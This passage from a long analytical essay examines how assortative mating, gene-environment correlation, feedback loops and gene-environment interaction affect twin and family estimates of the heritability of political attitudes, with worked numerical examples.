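Convergence over time is probably not the main reason partners think alike. Hatemi and colleagues report that, on most attitudes, spouses do not grow more alike over the years. Miculka and Imhoff (2026), in *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes*, surveyed two sets of couples twice. Partners' positions on a left-right scale correlated at .49 in one set and .66 in the other, and the couples did not become more alike between surveys. The first set is weak evidence because only 76 of its 249 couples took the second survey, about two months later. These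 couples had been together for 6.6 years on average, so they could have grown more alike before the first survey.

Common background is harder to rule out. In the Virginia data, spouses' views still correlated among people of the same denomination, frequency of church attendance, income or education. Adjusting for age and education also made little difference for Miculka and Imhoff's couples. But Sjaarda and Kutalik (2023), in *Partner choice, confounding and trait convergence all contribute to phenotypic partner similarity*, found a larger role for background across 118 traits in 51,664 British couples. They used genetic variants as stand-ins for traits, because a person's DNA doesn't change to match a partner's. They found evidence of partner choice for 64 traits, but for 40 of these, couples were more alike than choice could explain. Differences in household income accounted for about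 30% of the correlations between partners.

DNA can also show that partners have become more alike since they got together. British partners' vitamin D levels correlate at .50, but *Parental haplotype reconstruction in up to 440,209 UK and Estonian individuals* found almost no similarity between partners in the genetic variants that influence those levels. The levels presumably converge because partners come to share a diet and a way of life.

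Alford and colleagues used data from twins to test whether parents agree because they chose like-minded partners or because they persuaded each other. Controlling for the parents' agreement should lower the correlations for both kinds of twins equally if the parents persuaded each other, but only the fraternal correlation if like-minded people with similar genes married. With the control, the identical twins' correlation on the conservatism index fell only from .65 to .64, while the fraternal twins' fell from .43 to .37. The heritability estimate rose from .43 to .53, and the estimate for the shared environment halved, from .22 to .11. This is the pattern expected if people chose like-minded partners, but the estimates with the control come from only 173 identical and 131 fraternal pairs, so the fall of .06 in the fraternal correlation could easily be chance.

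### What each relative adds

Hatemi and colleagues tried to solve the problem by studying whole families. Their model fits the correlations between the Virginia twins, their parents and their non-twin siblings all at once, separately for men and women.

The comparison of identical and fraternal twins still provides most of the information about genes. Ordinary siblings are as alike genetically as fraternal twins, so if fraternal twins have more similar attitudes, the model attributes the excess to an environment that only twins share. On school prayer, sisters correlated at .44 and female fraternal twins at .46, which leaves little for such an environment to explain. It was statistically significant in only six of 56 tests. (This is weaker support for the equal environments assumption than Hatemi and colleagues suggest, because treatment that only identical twins receive would not make fraternal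 twins more alike than other siblings.)

The model uses the correlation between parents to estimate how far their children's genetic resemblance to each other exceeds one half. It also uses the resemblance between parents and children to help separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. It sets the share of genes that a parent passes on at one half, and so can predict how alike parents and children should be for genetic reasons. It attributes any remaining resemblance to what parents teach or show by example, which Hatemi and colleagues call vertical cultural inheritance.

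Data on parents and siblings also help test whether genetic effects are additive. Identical twins share every combination of genes, but combinations break up when parents have children. If combinations mattered much, identical twins would be very alike and all other relatives much less so. Extended family studies find this pattern for personality. For attitudes in the Virginia data, the correlations for fraternal twins, siblings, and parents and children are all around half of those for identical twins, which is what additive effects would produce.

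Finally, the model uses the older twins' answers to the repeat survey to separate measurement error from the non-shared environment.

The table gives their results for women's views on school prayer, for the liberal-conservative index and for party identification.

| Source of variation | School prayer, women | Index, men | Index, women | Party, men | Party, women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
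| Additive genes | .64 | .58 | .34 | .13 | .10 |
| Cultural inheritance from parents | .00 | .01 | .09 | .16 | .22 |
| Other environment shared by siblings | .00 | .00 | .00 | .14 | .06 |
| Environment shared only by twins | .05 | .01 | .05 | .08 | .16 |
| Non-shared environment | .20 | .01 | .01 | .38 | .36 |
| Gene-environment covariance | −.04 | .01 | .16 | .11 | .10 |
| Measurement error | .14 | .38 | .34 | not measured | not measured |

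Among these women, the twin formulas gave school prayer a heritability of .40, a shared environment of .26 and a non-shared environment of .34. The family model gives a heritability of .643. Retesting explains little of this rise, because it mainly divides the .34 into .20 for the non-shared environment and .14 for error. Most of the rise comes from assortative mating. With a partner correlation (m) of .647 and a heritability (h²) of .643, the twin formulas should wrongly attribute m h⁴, or .27, to the shared environment, which is close to the .26 they gave it.

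The twin formulas suggest that growing up in the same family matters a good deal for views on school prayer, while the family model suggests that it hardly matters, even though both start from nearly the same twin correlations. The results differ mostly because the family model assumes that couples match on the attitude itself and are therefore as alike genetically as m h² implies.

### Ideology and party

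Genes account for only 13% of the variation in party identification among men and 10% among women, and parents' cultural influence accounts for more in both sexes. Alford and colleagues had predicted this by analogy with religion. Children of Methodists tend to become Methodists because their parents raise them that way, while genes have more influence on how religious they are.

Assortative mating can't explain the strong family influence on party affiliation. Couples do tend to match on party, and only 24 of 543 pairs of parents in the Virginia survey belonged to opposing parties. But correcting for this changes the heritability estimate little when heritability is low. Even if partners correlated at .65, the correction would raise the twin estimate of .14 to only about .16.

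Alford and colleagues use party identification to defend the twin method. They argue that a flaw that inflated heritability estimates in general would have inflated this one too. Their argument counts against a bias of the same size for every trait, but identical twins might still influence each other's opinions more than their party loyalties. The same twins also reacted to the words "Democrats" and "Republicans" in the list of attitudes. Heritability for those reactions averaged .31, close to the average for all the attitudes. It seems that people largely learn from their families which party they belong to, while their feelings about the parties are about as heritable as their other opinions.

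Two other political attitudes show a similar contrast. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for obedience, tradition and the punishment of deviance, and social dominance orientation is a preference for hierarchy between groups. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, a twin family study from 2025, cites earlier correlations that combine people's own answers with ratings by others to remove error. The correlations for authoritarianism were .88 for identical twins and .60 for fraternal twins, while those for social dominance were .66 and .62.

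The twin formulas convert these into shared-environment estimates of .32 for authoritarianism and .58 for social dominance. Partners in Miculka and Imhoff's first sample correlated at .41 in authoritarianism. If partners matched on it directly, assortative mating would account for nearly all of the .32. It would account for almost none of the .58, because the heritability of social dominance in these data is only .08. A large shared-environment estimate may therefore reflect assortative mating for one attitude and real family influence for another.

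### Results that strain the family model

Some of the differences between men and women in Hatemi and colleagues' estimates are hard to believe. Heritability for attitudes to unmarried couples living together is .40 for men and .84 for women, while for nuclear power it is .48 for men and .13 for women. Genes may well affect men and women differently, but at least some of the gaps between the sexes are probably noise, since their direction varies from one sample to another. When Alford and colleagues compared 12 similar attitudes in two countries, average heritability was higher for men in Virginia (.35 against .29) and higher for women in Australia (.37 against .24). In a British sample discussed in Feldman and Ramachandran's *Missing compared to what?* (2018), genes explained 72% of the variation in radicalism among men and 24% among women.

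The results for the index are also odd. An index that adds up 28 answers should be more reliable than any single answer, but the model attributes over a third of its variance to measurement error, compared with 14% for school prayer. That leaves only 1% for the non-shared environment, which would mean that almost nothing outside the family has a lasting effect on whether a person is liberal or conservative.

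The negative covariances are a more serious problem. Parents who pass on both genes and culture create a correlation between the two in their children. *The estimation of environmental and genetic parental influences* gives the example of educated parents who pass on genes that favour education and also read to their children, which produces a positive covariance. In the Virginia results, however, 42 of the 52 covariances for single attitudes are negative. Hatemi and colleagues take this to mean that social forces tend to oppose inherited leanings, although they stress that most of the estimates are small and uncertain.

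For a few attitudes they are large. Heritability for women's views on immigration is .63 in the family model, although identical twin sisters' views correlated at only .46. In the basic twin model, heritability can't exceed the identical twins' correlation. The family model allows a higher figure because it includes a covariance of −.23, which cancels out much of the genetic variance. Without that term, the model could not reproduce the twins' answers.

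The negative term comes from the correlations between parents and children. If genes alone made parents and children alike and couples matched on the attitude itself, the parent-child correlation would be h²(1 + m) ÷ 2. For immigration, with a partner correlation (m) of .316, this comes to about .42. The actual correlations were .22 between mothers and daughters and .20 between fathers and daughters. The model closes this gap by treating parents' influence as pushing daughters away from their parents' views. Some daughters may rebel, but it would be strange if parents' example turned daughters against their parents' views on immigration, foreign aid and socialism while reinforcing their parents' views on abortion and gay rights.

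A simpler explanation is that parents and children answered the survey at different ages. If the genes that influence answers at 30 differ slightly from those that influence them at 60, parents and children will be less alike than the formula predicts. Hatemi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model this. Alternatively, the assumption about how couples match may be wrong.

### How far the assumptions can move an estimate

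Research on IQ has a longer record of such problems. Feldman and Ramachandran report that a group at the University of Hawaii estimated the heritability of IQ at .75 in 1974 and .67 in 1976, both times assuming that couples paired at random. In 1982, with somewhat more data and a model that included assortative mating, the same group estimated .31 for genes and .42 for cultural inheritance. Other researchers who modelled both assortative mating and cultural inheritance had already estimated heritability at .30 and .32.

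These corrections lowered heritability estimates, whereas Hatemi and colleagues' correction mostly raised them. This is because the IQ researchers relied heavily on the resemblance between parents and children. A child resembles its mother partly because she resembles its father, so estimates of genetic influence from this kind of evidence are too high if they ignore assortative mating. Estimates from twin comparisons are too low if they ignore it. The IQ models also did not require identical and fraternal twins to have equally similar environments.

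Feldman and Ramachandran go further and argue that cultural transmission can be mistaken for heritability. They built a simple model in which a child's chance of acquiring a trait depends on one gene and on whether its parents have the trait, with a correlation of .5 between partners. They made the genetic and parental effects equally strong and applied the twin formulas to the result. In one version, the estimated environmental share was about three times the genetic share. They then changed only how the effects combined, so that one copy of the gene had the same effect as two, and one parent with the trait had the same effect as two. The estimated genetic share was then almost twice the environmental share.

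This is good evidence that the estimated shares don't measure the relative strength of causes, but it doesn't show that culture can produce heritability in twin studies when genes have no effect. When Feldman and Ramachandran removed the gene's effect from their model, the twin estimate of heritability was correctly zero, because parents who pass on their views to all their children make identical and fraternal twins alike to the same degree. Cultural transmission can mimic genetic effects in studies without twins. In twin studies, it can distort the estimated size of a real genetic effect.

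### Couples who match on something else

People may pair up on a trait that is merely related to the one a researcher measures. For example, couples who match on height will also have similar arm lengths. Sunde and colleagues call this indirect assortment. When it occurs, the formula m h² no longer gives the genetic correlation between partners. They tested for it using data on the education of 1.5 million Norwegians in 212,070 extended families, including twins and their partners.

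The partners of identical twins are especially useful for studying what people match on. Partners' education correlated at .47 and identical twins' at .71. If people matched on education itself, a person's education should correlate with that of their partner's identical twin at .47 × .71, or about .33. Sunde and colleagues found a correlation close to .47. This suggests that people match on things identical twins share, such as family background or inherited abilities, and that differences in schooling between the twins matter little. *Familial Resemblance of Borderline Personality Disorder Features* applied the same kind of comparison to a personality disorder.

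Sunde and colleagues estimated that partners correlate at .68 on the hidden factor they match on. The environment siblings share explained more of the variation in this factor (42%) than genes did (29%). Even so, the genetic correlation between partners was .34, higher than the roughly .20 expected from direct matching. *Modeling assortative mating and genetic similarities between partners, siblings, and in-laws* had earlier used a different method and estimated the genetic correlation at .37, above the .25 expected for half-siblings.

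When Sunde and colleagues forced their model to assume direct matching, it fitted the data much worse. Under that assumption, genes accounted for almost all the resemblance between parents and children, and the estimated correlation between genes and environment was negative. Without it, genes explained 62% of the resemblance and the environment explained the rest. A German family study, *Conventional twin studies overestimate the environmental differences between families*, had concluded that genes fully explained why parents and children have similar levels of education. The Norwegian results suggest that such a conclusion may depend on what the model assumes about how partners match.

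The same fault could explain the negative covariances in the Virginia attitudes, since Hatemi and colleagues also assumed direct matching. But the Norwegian results concern education, so they can't show what couples match on when they agree about school prayer. If couples match mainly on upbringing, and their genes for the attitude are no more alike than strangers' genes, the twin estimate of .40 needs no correction. If their genetic correlation is .20, heritability is .50, and if they match on the attitude itself, it is around .64. Couples agree even within the same denomination and level of churchgoing, which makes .40 less likely but doesn't establish .64.

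Partners can also match across different traits. *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* points out that people choose a partner as a whole rather than one trait at a time. If devout people often marry people who favour harsh punishment, their children tend to inherit the variants behind both leanings. After some generations, the two attitudes will be genetically correlated even if no gene influences both. Alford and colleagues suggest that genes may help explain why opinions fall into a similar left-right pattern in many countries. Some of the genetic overlap between those opinions could instead come from generations of people marrying others with the same general outlook.

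## Genes that act through chosen and evoked environments

A heritability estimate includes every effect of genetic differences, however indirect. Genes influence how a person's brain develops, but also how other people treat that person and the company that person chooses. The last two influences are examples of gene-environment correlation.

### Passive, evocative and active correlation

Robert Plomin, John DeFries and John Loehlin distinguished three forms of genotype-environment correlation in 1977, as Plomin (2014) recalls in *Genotype-Environment Correlation in the Era of DNA*. Scarr and McCartney (1983), in *How People Make Their Own Environments*, built the three forms into a theory of child development.

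Passive correlation arises without any action by the child, because parents supply both the child's genes and the child's home. Authoritarian parents, for example, may pass on genes that incline their children towards obedience and also take them to a strict church every Sunday.

In evocative correlation, other people respond to a child's genetically influenced traits. Scarr and McCartney note that teachers react differently to hyperactive children than to children with an acceptable amount of energy. A placid child who is always praised for keeping the rules might come to respect authority, while a restless one who is always in trouble might come to resent it.

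Active correlation arises when people choose their environments. Young adults with conservative leanings, for example, may pick conservative friends and news sources, which then confirm those leanings. Scarr and McCartney called this niche-picking and thought it the most powerful of the three forms of correlation. They expected active correlation to strengthen and passive correlation to weaken between infancy and adolescence, as children do more outside the family.

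Researchers can check whether environments depend on genes by treating the environment as a trait in an ordinary twin study. Plomin cites a review of 55 such studies, in which the average heritability of 35 environmental measures was 27%. In a review of 32 studies of parenting, the average was 23%. Some environmental measures are people's own descriptions of their surroundings, so part of this heritability may come from how people see their lives rather than what happens to them. Still, it would be surprising if none of it reflected actual differences in their environments.

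### Where the ACE model puts each form

Passive correlation goes into the shared environment. Twins have the same parents whether they are identical or fraternal, so a match between the parents' genes and the home they provide makes both kinds of twins more alike by the same amount. Suppose that genes account for 40% of the variation in authoritarianism, the home for 10%, and the passive correlation between them for another 17%. Then:

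rMZ = .40 + .10 + .17 = .67

rDZ = .20 + .10 + .17 = .47

A = 2(.67 − .47) = .40

C = .67 − .40 = .27

The first two percentages are invented, but the 17% comes from *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, which analysed 1,440 German twin families and corrected for measurement error. The same study found a negligible passive correlation for social dominance orientation. The paper's explanation is that authoritarian parents build their outlook into family life, for example through religious practice, whereas people mostly express a preference for group hierarchy outside the home.

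Evocative and active correlation go into the genetic component. Let G be a person's genetic leaning and E the environment that person ends up in, each with a variance of 1. Let c be the effect of G on E, b the effect of E on the attitude, and d the effect of G on the attitude by any other route. The total effect of G is then d + bc, and:

A = (d + bc)²

If genes have no influence on the environment and their direct effect on a trait, d, is .6, heritability is .6 squared, or .36. If d is zero and genes act only through the environment, with path coefficients c = .75 and b = .8, heritability is also .36, because .75 × .8 = .6. Provided twins have nothing else in common that matters, identical twins correlate at .36 and fraternal twins at .18 in both cases, so researchers could not tell the two cases apart with any amount of this kind of twin data.

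When both routes operate, the share of heritability that is direct may not have a definite value. If the direct effect d and the indirect effect bc are each .3, heritability is again .36. Each route alone would have produced .09. The other .18 arises only because both routes push the same people in the same direction.

All of this counts as genetic under the definition of heritability. If everyone had the same DNA, the differences that genes produce directly would vanish, and so would the differences that arise because people's genes lead them into different environments. Passive correlation would vanish too, so the twin formulas' treatment of the passive form is arguably inconsistent with that definition.

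### Red hair and a place at university

The sociologist Christopher Jencks devised the best-known example of an indirect effect. Byrnes quotes it from a recent book by Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist and leading behaviour geneticist. In an imaginary society, people despise children with red hair. The children's mothers don't feed them properly, other children bully them and schools discriminate against them. They grow up with low IQ scores, among other problems, so genes for red hair look like genes for IQ.

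Some made-up numbers show how this would appear in a study. Suppose that one child in five has red hair, that the mistreatment costs each of them 15 IQ points, and that no other genetic difference affects IQ. With the usual standard deviation of 15, the total variance is 225. Hair colour accounts for .2 × .8 × 15², or 36, of it:

heritability = 36 ÷ 225 = .16

If people stopped mistreating red-haired children, the heritability would fall to zero and the average IQ would rise by three points, with no change in anybody's DNA. Studying adopted children would not reveal the cause, because a red-haired child who moved to another family in the same society would still be bullied. Turkheimer suggests that anyone who finds the example trivial should substitute skin colour for hair colour.

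Red-haired adults in this society would presumably also trust schools and neighbours less than other people do. A twin study would then find that distrust is heritable, even though the relevant genes only make pigment in the body.

Genes can affect attitudes indirectly even when no prejudice is involved. For example, genes influence verbal ability, and people with high verbal ability are more likely to go to university, where some may pick up liberal views. In a twin study, the resulting differences in opinion would count as genetic. If the same universities taught conservative views instead, the same genes would be associated with conservatism.

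A chain like this can produce little heritability by itself, because its effect shrinks at every step. Suppose the three links have standardised effects of .7, .5 and .3, which seem fairly generous. Their product is .105, and squaring that gives a heritability of about .01. To produce a heritability of .40 by itself, a chain would need a combined effect of about .63.

Several chains together could account for more of the variation, particularly if they start from the same genes, because their effects add up before squaring. Four chains of this strength would then account for about 18% of the variation, not 4%. In Jonathan Haidt's account of ideology, which *Great minds think different* summarises, effects accumulate in this way. Genes influence personality, personality leads children down different paths, and by adulthood people have life stories that suit some ideologies better than others.

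### How a small difference grows

Choosing an environment can also set off a feedback loop. William Dickens and James Flynn described one in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (2001). A boy whose genes make him slightly taller and quicker than his friends enjoys basketball more, so he practises more, gets into the school team and receives coaching there. He ends up a far better player than his friends.

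Dickens and Flynn were writing about IQ, but a stripped-down version of their idea works for attitudes. Suppose that each year a person's position on some issue is the sum of a constant genetic push, that year's luck, and a fraction k of the previous year's position, which comes back to the person through friends and media chosen to fit it:

position this year = genetic push + luck + k × position last year

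Suppose two people have the same luck, but one person's genetic push is one point larger each year. If half of each year's gap carries over to the next (k = .5), the gap between them is 1 point in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third, and it levels off at 2. If k is .8, it levels off at 5.

Feedback amplifies both luck and the genetic push, but heritability rises because the genes push the same way every year, while good and bad years partly cancel out. The table assumes that luck varies four times as much as the genetic push in any one year, and that nobody has a position before the first year.

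| Feedback (k) | Heritability in year 1 | Heritability in year 5 | Heritability in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | .20 | .20 | .20 |
| .5 | .20 | .41 | .43 |
| .8 | .20 | .53 | .69 |

The genes' direct effect is the same in every condition, but heritability more than triples when feedback is strong because of how people act on their small initial leanings.

The same loop amplifies any lasting outside influence. If k is .8 and some change in society pushes everyone one point to the left each year, the average eventually moves five points to the left, and heritability doesn't change. Dickens and Flynn used this to explain how average IQ scores could rise as fast as they did in the Netherlands even though IQ is highly heritable. On this view, high heritability may even be a sign that a trait responds strongly to a lasting change in the environment. This is true only if feedback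 is the reason heritability is high, and we can't tell from the estimate whether it is.

### When genetic influence on attitudes appears

If people's choices produce much of the heritability of political attitudes, it should be low in children, who have little control over where they live or whom they meet. Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, tested this with twins followed through childhood and adolescence and a separate group of adult twins. They found no genetic influence before young adulthood, as identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins. The influence of the shared environment grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among twins who had left their parents' home, and it remained stable for the rest of adult life.

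Scarr and McCartney's theory predicts this pattern, and *Great minds think different* offers the same explanation: young adults who leave home are free to find surroundings that suit their predispositions. Careless answers to political questions in childhood are a less likely explanation, because they would also have hidden the influence of the shared environment, which was clearly visible and rising. A more serious alternative is that genes have the same effect throughout while parents' influence fades. If the genetic variance stays at 2 and the non-shared variance at 4, while the shared variance falls from 10 to 2, heritability doubles from .125 to .25. This could explain a low heritability in adolescence that a study failed to detect, but not a true zero.

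The adults and adolescents were also different people, so some of the contrast may reflect generational differences. Young people who leave home early probably also differ from those who stay.

Later results are mixed. In *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, Kandler, Instinske and Bell describe a German study from 2020 which found that, for left-right orientation, passive correlation was weaker and genetic variance greater in young adults than in adolescents. They preregistered the prediction that authoritarianism and social dominance would show the same pattern, and compared twins aged about 15, 21 and 27. But genetic variance did not rise significantly with age for either attitude, and passive correlation did not fall.

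The influence on authoritarianism of environments that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings did grow, from negligible at 15 to statistically significant in the two older groups. Kandler and his co-authors suggest that twins talk about politics more once they can vote, or that they have the same friends. So leaving adolescence may expose people to new social influences as much as it lets them act on their genetic leanings.

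The test was not a strong one, since it measured each attitude with only four questions and the paper acknowledges that the age groups were rather small for detecting differences. I would not conclude from it that genetic variance stays constant.

Among adults, genes seem to contribute to the stability of ideology but not to changes in it. Dolan (2024) reports in *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* that the ten-year study tracing such changes to the environment covered 2,471 Danish twin pairs born between 1970 and 1989. Genes contributed only to where people started and how consistent they remained. If feedback were still widening the gaps between people in their thirties, genes should have predicted the direction in which each person's ideology changed. Either the feedback has stopped widening the gaps by that age, as it nearly has by year 5 in the middle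 row of the table, or it was never very strong. The study could also have missed a small genetic effect, because changes contain the errors of two surveys and are therefore harder to measure than positions.

*Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* tested whether teenagers' openness predicts later shifts in their social attitudes, as it should if open-minded teenagers seek out surroundings that make them more liberal. The relationship was not statistically significant, and changes in openness between adolescence and young adulthood were unrelated to changes in political values.

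### Whether indirect effects deserve the name "genetic"

Researchers were arguing over what to call these effects before most of the evidence existed. Plomin recounts that a geneticist named Roberts thought it mattered "not one whit" whether genes work through the external environment or through the ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. Loehlin replied in the 1977 paper that "in practice it often matters quite a few whits", especially to anyone who wants to intervene. Changing how parents behave is very different from changing how cells make proteins, even if both would have the same effect on a child.

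Byrnes agrees with Roberts about the definition of heritability. In his example, genes make a boy strong-willed, his parents respond by being stricter and less affectionate, and this leaves him depressed decades later, though Byrnes doubts that the last step happens in reality. He says that a twin study would be right to count the depression as heritable, and that anyone who sees a problem here has misunderstood the word. Turkheimer uses the red-haired children to show how hard it is to identify causes from genetic correlations. The two positions are compatible because Byrnes is describing what a heritability estimate includes, while Turkheimer is concerned with what people may infer from it.

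The philosopher Neven Sesardić defended heritability estimates more combatively in *Making Sense of Heritability* (2005). He objected to critics who dismiss the estimates because a story like Jencks's could be true. He argued that whether it is true of a particular trait is a matter for research, and that researchers would have a good chance of noticing if a whole society starved its red-haired children. His reply is fair when the environmental route from genes to a trait is that conspicuous, but it is less reassuring about political attitudes, which could depend on many small routes that nobody has thought to measure.

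Whether these effects are evidence that genes specify values depends on what determines people's choices and how others treat them. In the feedback model, people choose their friends by the attitude itself, so genes must already have given them some leaning in that direction, which the environment then enlarges. In the university example, people choose by ability, and the political content comes entirely from the university. The red-haired children choose nothing, and their distrust comes from how others treat them. All three would raise heritability, but only the first requires genes to influence anything resembling a value before the environment has any effect.

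### Designs that can separate the routes

Adoption removes passive gene-environment correlation, because adoptive parents don't pass their genes to the child. If the home predicts children's attitudes equally well in adoptive and biological families, genes shared by parents and children don't explain the link. Adoption doesn't remove the evoked and chosen forms of correlation, because adopted children's inherited looks and temperament still affect how people treat them and which environments they choose.

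Plomin also recommends studying the children of twins. A daughter is as close genetically to her mother's identical twin as to her mother. If her attitudes are nevertheless closer to her mother's than to her aunt's, living with her mother probably explains the difference. The daughter could still have influenced her mother, so an extended version of the design adds families in which the children are the twins.

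Researchers can study a single route by measuring the environment involved. For example, they can compare identical twins of whom only one went to university, because the twins' genes can't explain why they now disagree. If the twins agreed beforehand and the one who went is regularly more liberal afterwards, university is a likely cause. Combining this comparison with a twin study of who goes to university would give a rough estimate of bc. Such studies can find an environmental effect even where genes influence the environment. Plomin cites one in which chaos at home was partly heritable but its effect on children's later disruptive behaviour was environmental.

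Twin studies can't estimate the heritability of environments that both twins always share, such as their parents' income. Researchers can estimate it using DNA from unrelated children, by checking whether those who are genetically more alike also tend to grow up in more similar homes. This takes large samples. According to Plomin, a sample of 6,000 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a heritability of 15%, while a sample of 2,000 gives the same chance only if the heritability is 45%.

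In all of these designs, researchers estimate the direct effect, d, by subtracting the routes they have measured, so the estimate still includes every route through the environment that they left out.

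## How the heritability of values changes with the society

Suppose that answers to a question about respect for authority have a variance of 100 in some country, with 40 coming from genetic differences and 60 from differences in environment. Heritability is 40 ÷ 100, or .40. The government then sends every child to the same kind of school and allows only one broadcaster, and the environmental variance halves to 30. Heritability rises to 40 ÷ 70, or .57, although people's genes and the effects of those genes have not changed. If the country instead splits into sects with their own schools, and the environmental variance doubles to 120, heritability falls to 40 ÷ 160, or .25.

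A high heritability can therefore mean that people live in similar conditions. If a society raised all its children in exactly the same way, any value on which they still differed would have a heritability of 1, leaving aside luck and measurement error.

Heritability within two populations also doesn't explain the difference between them. *The heritability fallacy* (Moore and Shenk, 2016) retells a thought experiment of Richard Lewontin's. A gardener plants a handful of genetically varied seeds in a good nutrient solution and another handful in a poor one, with conditions uniform within each group. The heritability of height is 100% in both groups, yet the plants in the poor solution are shorter on average, entirely because of their environment. Moore and Shenk also report that South Koreans are nearly five inches taller on average than North Koreans, although their gene pools are much the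 same and height is close to 90% heritable in many populations. Similarly, if conservatism were highly heritable in each of two countries, that wouldn't explain why one was more conservative than the other.

### Average views that shift while heritability stays high

The two groups can also be the same country at different times. Gallup found that Americans' support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s, far too fast for the change to be genetic.

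To see how this is compatible with a high heritability, suppose that people answer "yes" if their underlying approval is above a certain threshold, and that approval follows a bell curve and has a heritability of .40. Support rises from 27% to 70% if everyone's approval increases by 1.14 standard deviations. The table shows how this increase affects people with different genetic leanings.

| Genetic leaning towards approval | Chance of support in 1996 | Chance of support in the early 2020s |
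| --- | --- | --- |
| Low (10th percentile) | 3% | 36% |
| Median | 21% | 75% |
| High (90th percentile) | 60% | 96% |

If approval of same-sex marriage rises equally for everyone, its heritability stays at .40, and genes still affect who is more likely to approve. But a person with a low genetic leaning toward approval is more likely to support same-sex marriage in the 2020s than a person with a median leaning was in 1996.

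Real shifts are probably less even. If young people change their minds before old people do, the environmental variance grows and heritability falls for a while. If nearly everybody ends up agreeing, there is little variation left to explain. And if people with certain genes respond more strongly to the same social change, genes and environment interact, and dividing the variance into separate genetic and environmental parts becomes less accurate.

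### Genes that work differently in different surroundings

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, a reprint of the 1974 paper that began much of this dispute) compares genes and environment to two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built.

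Researchers cannot divide one person's trait into genetic and environmental parts, so they divide the variation among many people instead. Lewontin argues that the result describes only the population they studied. He wants to know the reaction norm of each genotype, which is a graph of how the trait turns out for that genotype in every environment. Dividing the variance is informative if the graphs for different genotypes are parallel, because the genetic difference is then the same in every environment, but it can be badly misleading if the graphs cross.

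For example, suppose that there are two equally common genotypes, P and Q, and that children get either a strict or a lenient upbringing. Their scores for respect for authority as adults are:

| Genotype | Strict upbringing | Lenient upbringing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 20 | 10 |
| Q | 10 | 20 |

Heritability changes with the share of strict parents, even though the table stays the same. The total variance is 25 in each case. If half of all parents are strict, P and Q both average 15, so genetic variance and heritability are both zero. If 90% of parents are strict, P averages 19 and Q averages 11, so the genetic variance is 16 and heritability is .64. If all parents are strict, heritability is 1.

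The example also undermines the thought experiment of giving everyone the same DNA and seeing how much variation disappears. If everyone has genotype P and half the parents are strict, half the people score 20 and half score 10, so the variance is still 25. The variance is also 25 if everyone has a strict upbringing and P and Q stay equally common. Lewontin notes that removing one source of variation can even increase the total.

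Lewontin's real example is the survival of fruit fly larvae. Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky took chromosomes from a wild population, bred flies with two copies of each, and raised the larvae at three temperatures. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature, but most did better at some temperatures than others, and their graphs of survival against temperature crossed repeatedly. Lewontin concluded that human geneticists should stop looking for better ways of "estimating useless quantities".

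### How large interactions are in practice

Defenders of heritability accept that reaction norms could cross, but reply that they seldom seem to. According to Wahlsten's *The Intelligence of Heritability* (1994), the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that researchers can ignore interactions because tests for them are usually not statistically significant. Wahlsten, a critic of heritability estimates, answers that these tests are much weaker than tests for the separate effects of genes and environment. He and his colleagues spent two years on an experiment with 337 mice, which still gave them only about 21 in each group. They found some large effects of single factors, but the interactions usually fell short of significance, and Wahlsten did not think this proved there were none.

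A weak test can't show that interactions are common either. The most cited example comes from rats bred to be good or bad at learning mazes. The two lines differed greatly when raised in ordinary cages, but not in enriched or restricted ones. Wahlsten himself points out that the interaction in that experiment was not quite significant. His better evidence is a study of two mouse strains under four treatments, in which 18 of 19 measures of behaviour showed an interaction.

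Studies using human DNA now have much larger samples. The Infinitesimal's *Gene-environment interactions*, a review of this research, describes an analysis that tested 33 traits in ten environments and found interactions for 27 of the traits. Each interaction explained only 0.6% of the variance on average, and in most, the environment strengthened or weakened genetic effects overall without reversing them. Small effects can add up, however. Interactions between genes and eight aspects of lifestyle together explained 7.5% of the variation in body mass index, compared with 22% for genes acting independently of lifestyle.

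These results favour the defenders, but they mostly concern health and body measurements, and people in one country at one time experience only a small part of the range of possible environments. Lewontin had already warned that a study within a narrow range will usually underestimate the interaction across the full range. He also admitted that nobody can measure human reaction norms for complex traits, since researchers can't raise the same genotype in many different environments.

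To explain why Virginians disagreed about school prayer in 1986, a researcher needs to consider only the environments that Virginians had. But whether genes specify a value also depends on what would happen in other environments. A heritability estimate from one population can't establish that, even if interactions between genes and environment within that population are negligible.

### Where the twin formulas put an interaction

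Wright and colleagues noted that an interaction between genes and the shared environment inflates the heritability estimate, and Purcell (2002) shows why. Here A, C and E are a person's own genetic value, shared environment and non-shared environment, each with a variance of 1, and the small letters are the strengths of their effects. If genes interact with the shared environment:

attitude = aA + cC + iAC + eE

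Identical twins have the same A and the same C, so they also have the same AC. Fraternal twins have the same C but only half the genetic variance in common, so they share half of the interaction. With a total variance of 1:

rMZ = a² + c² + i²

rDZ = ½a² + c² + ½i²

2(rMZ − rDZ) = a² + i²

The usual formula counts the whole interaction between genes and the shared environment, i², as genetic. If genes interact with the non-shared environment instead, the product AE differs at random even between identical twins, so the formulas count it as non-shared environment.

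Twins in the P and Q example share an upbringing, so identical twins always have the same score and correlate at 1. If fraternal twins correlate at .5 in genotype, they also correlate at .5 in their scores. The heritability estimate is therefore 1 and the estimate for the shared environment is zero, however many parents are strict. Yet changing a child's upbringing would move that child's score from one extreme to the other.

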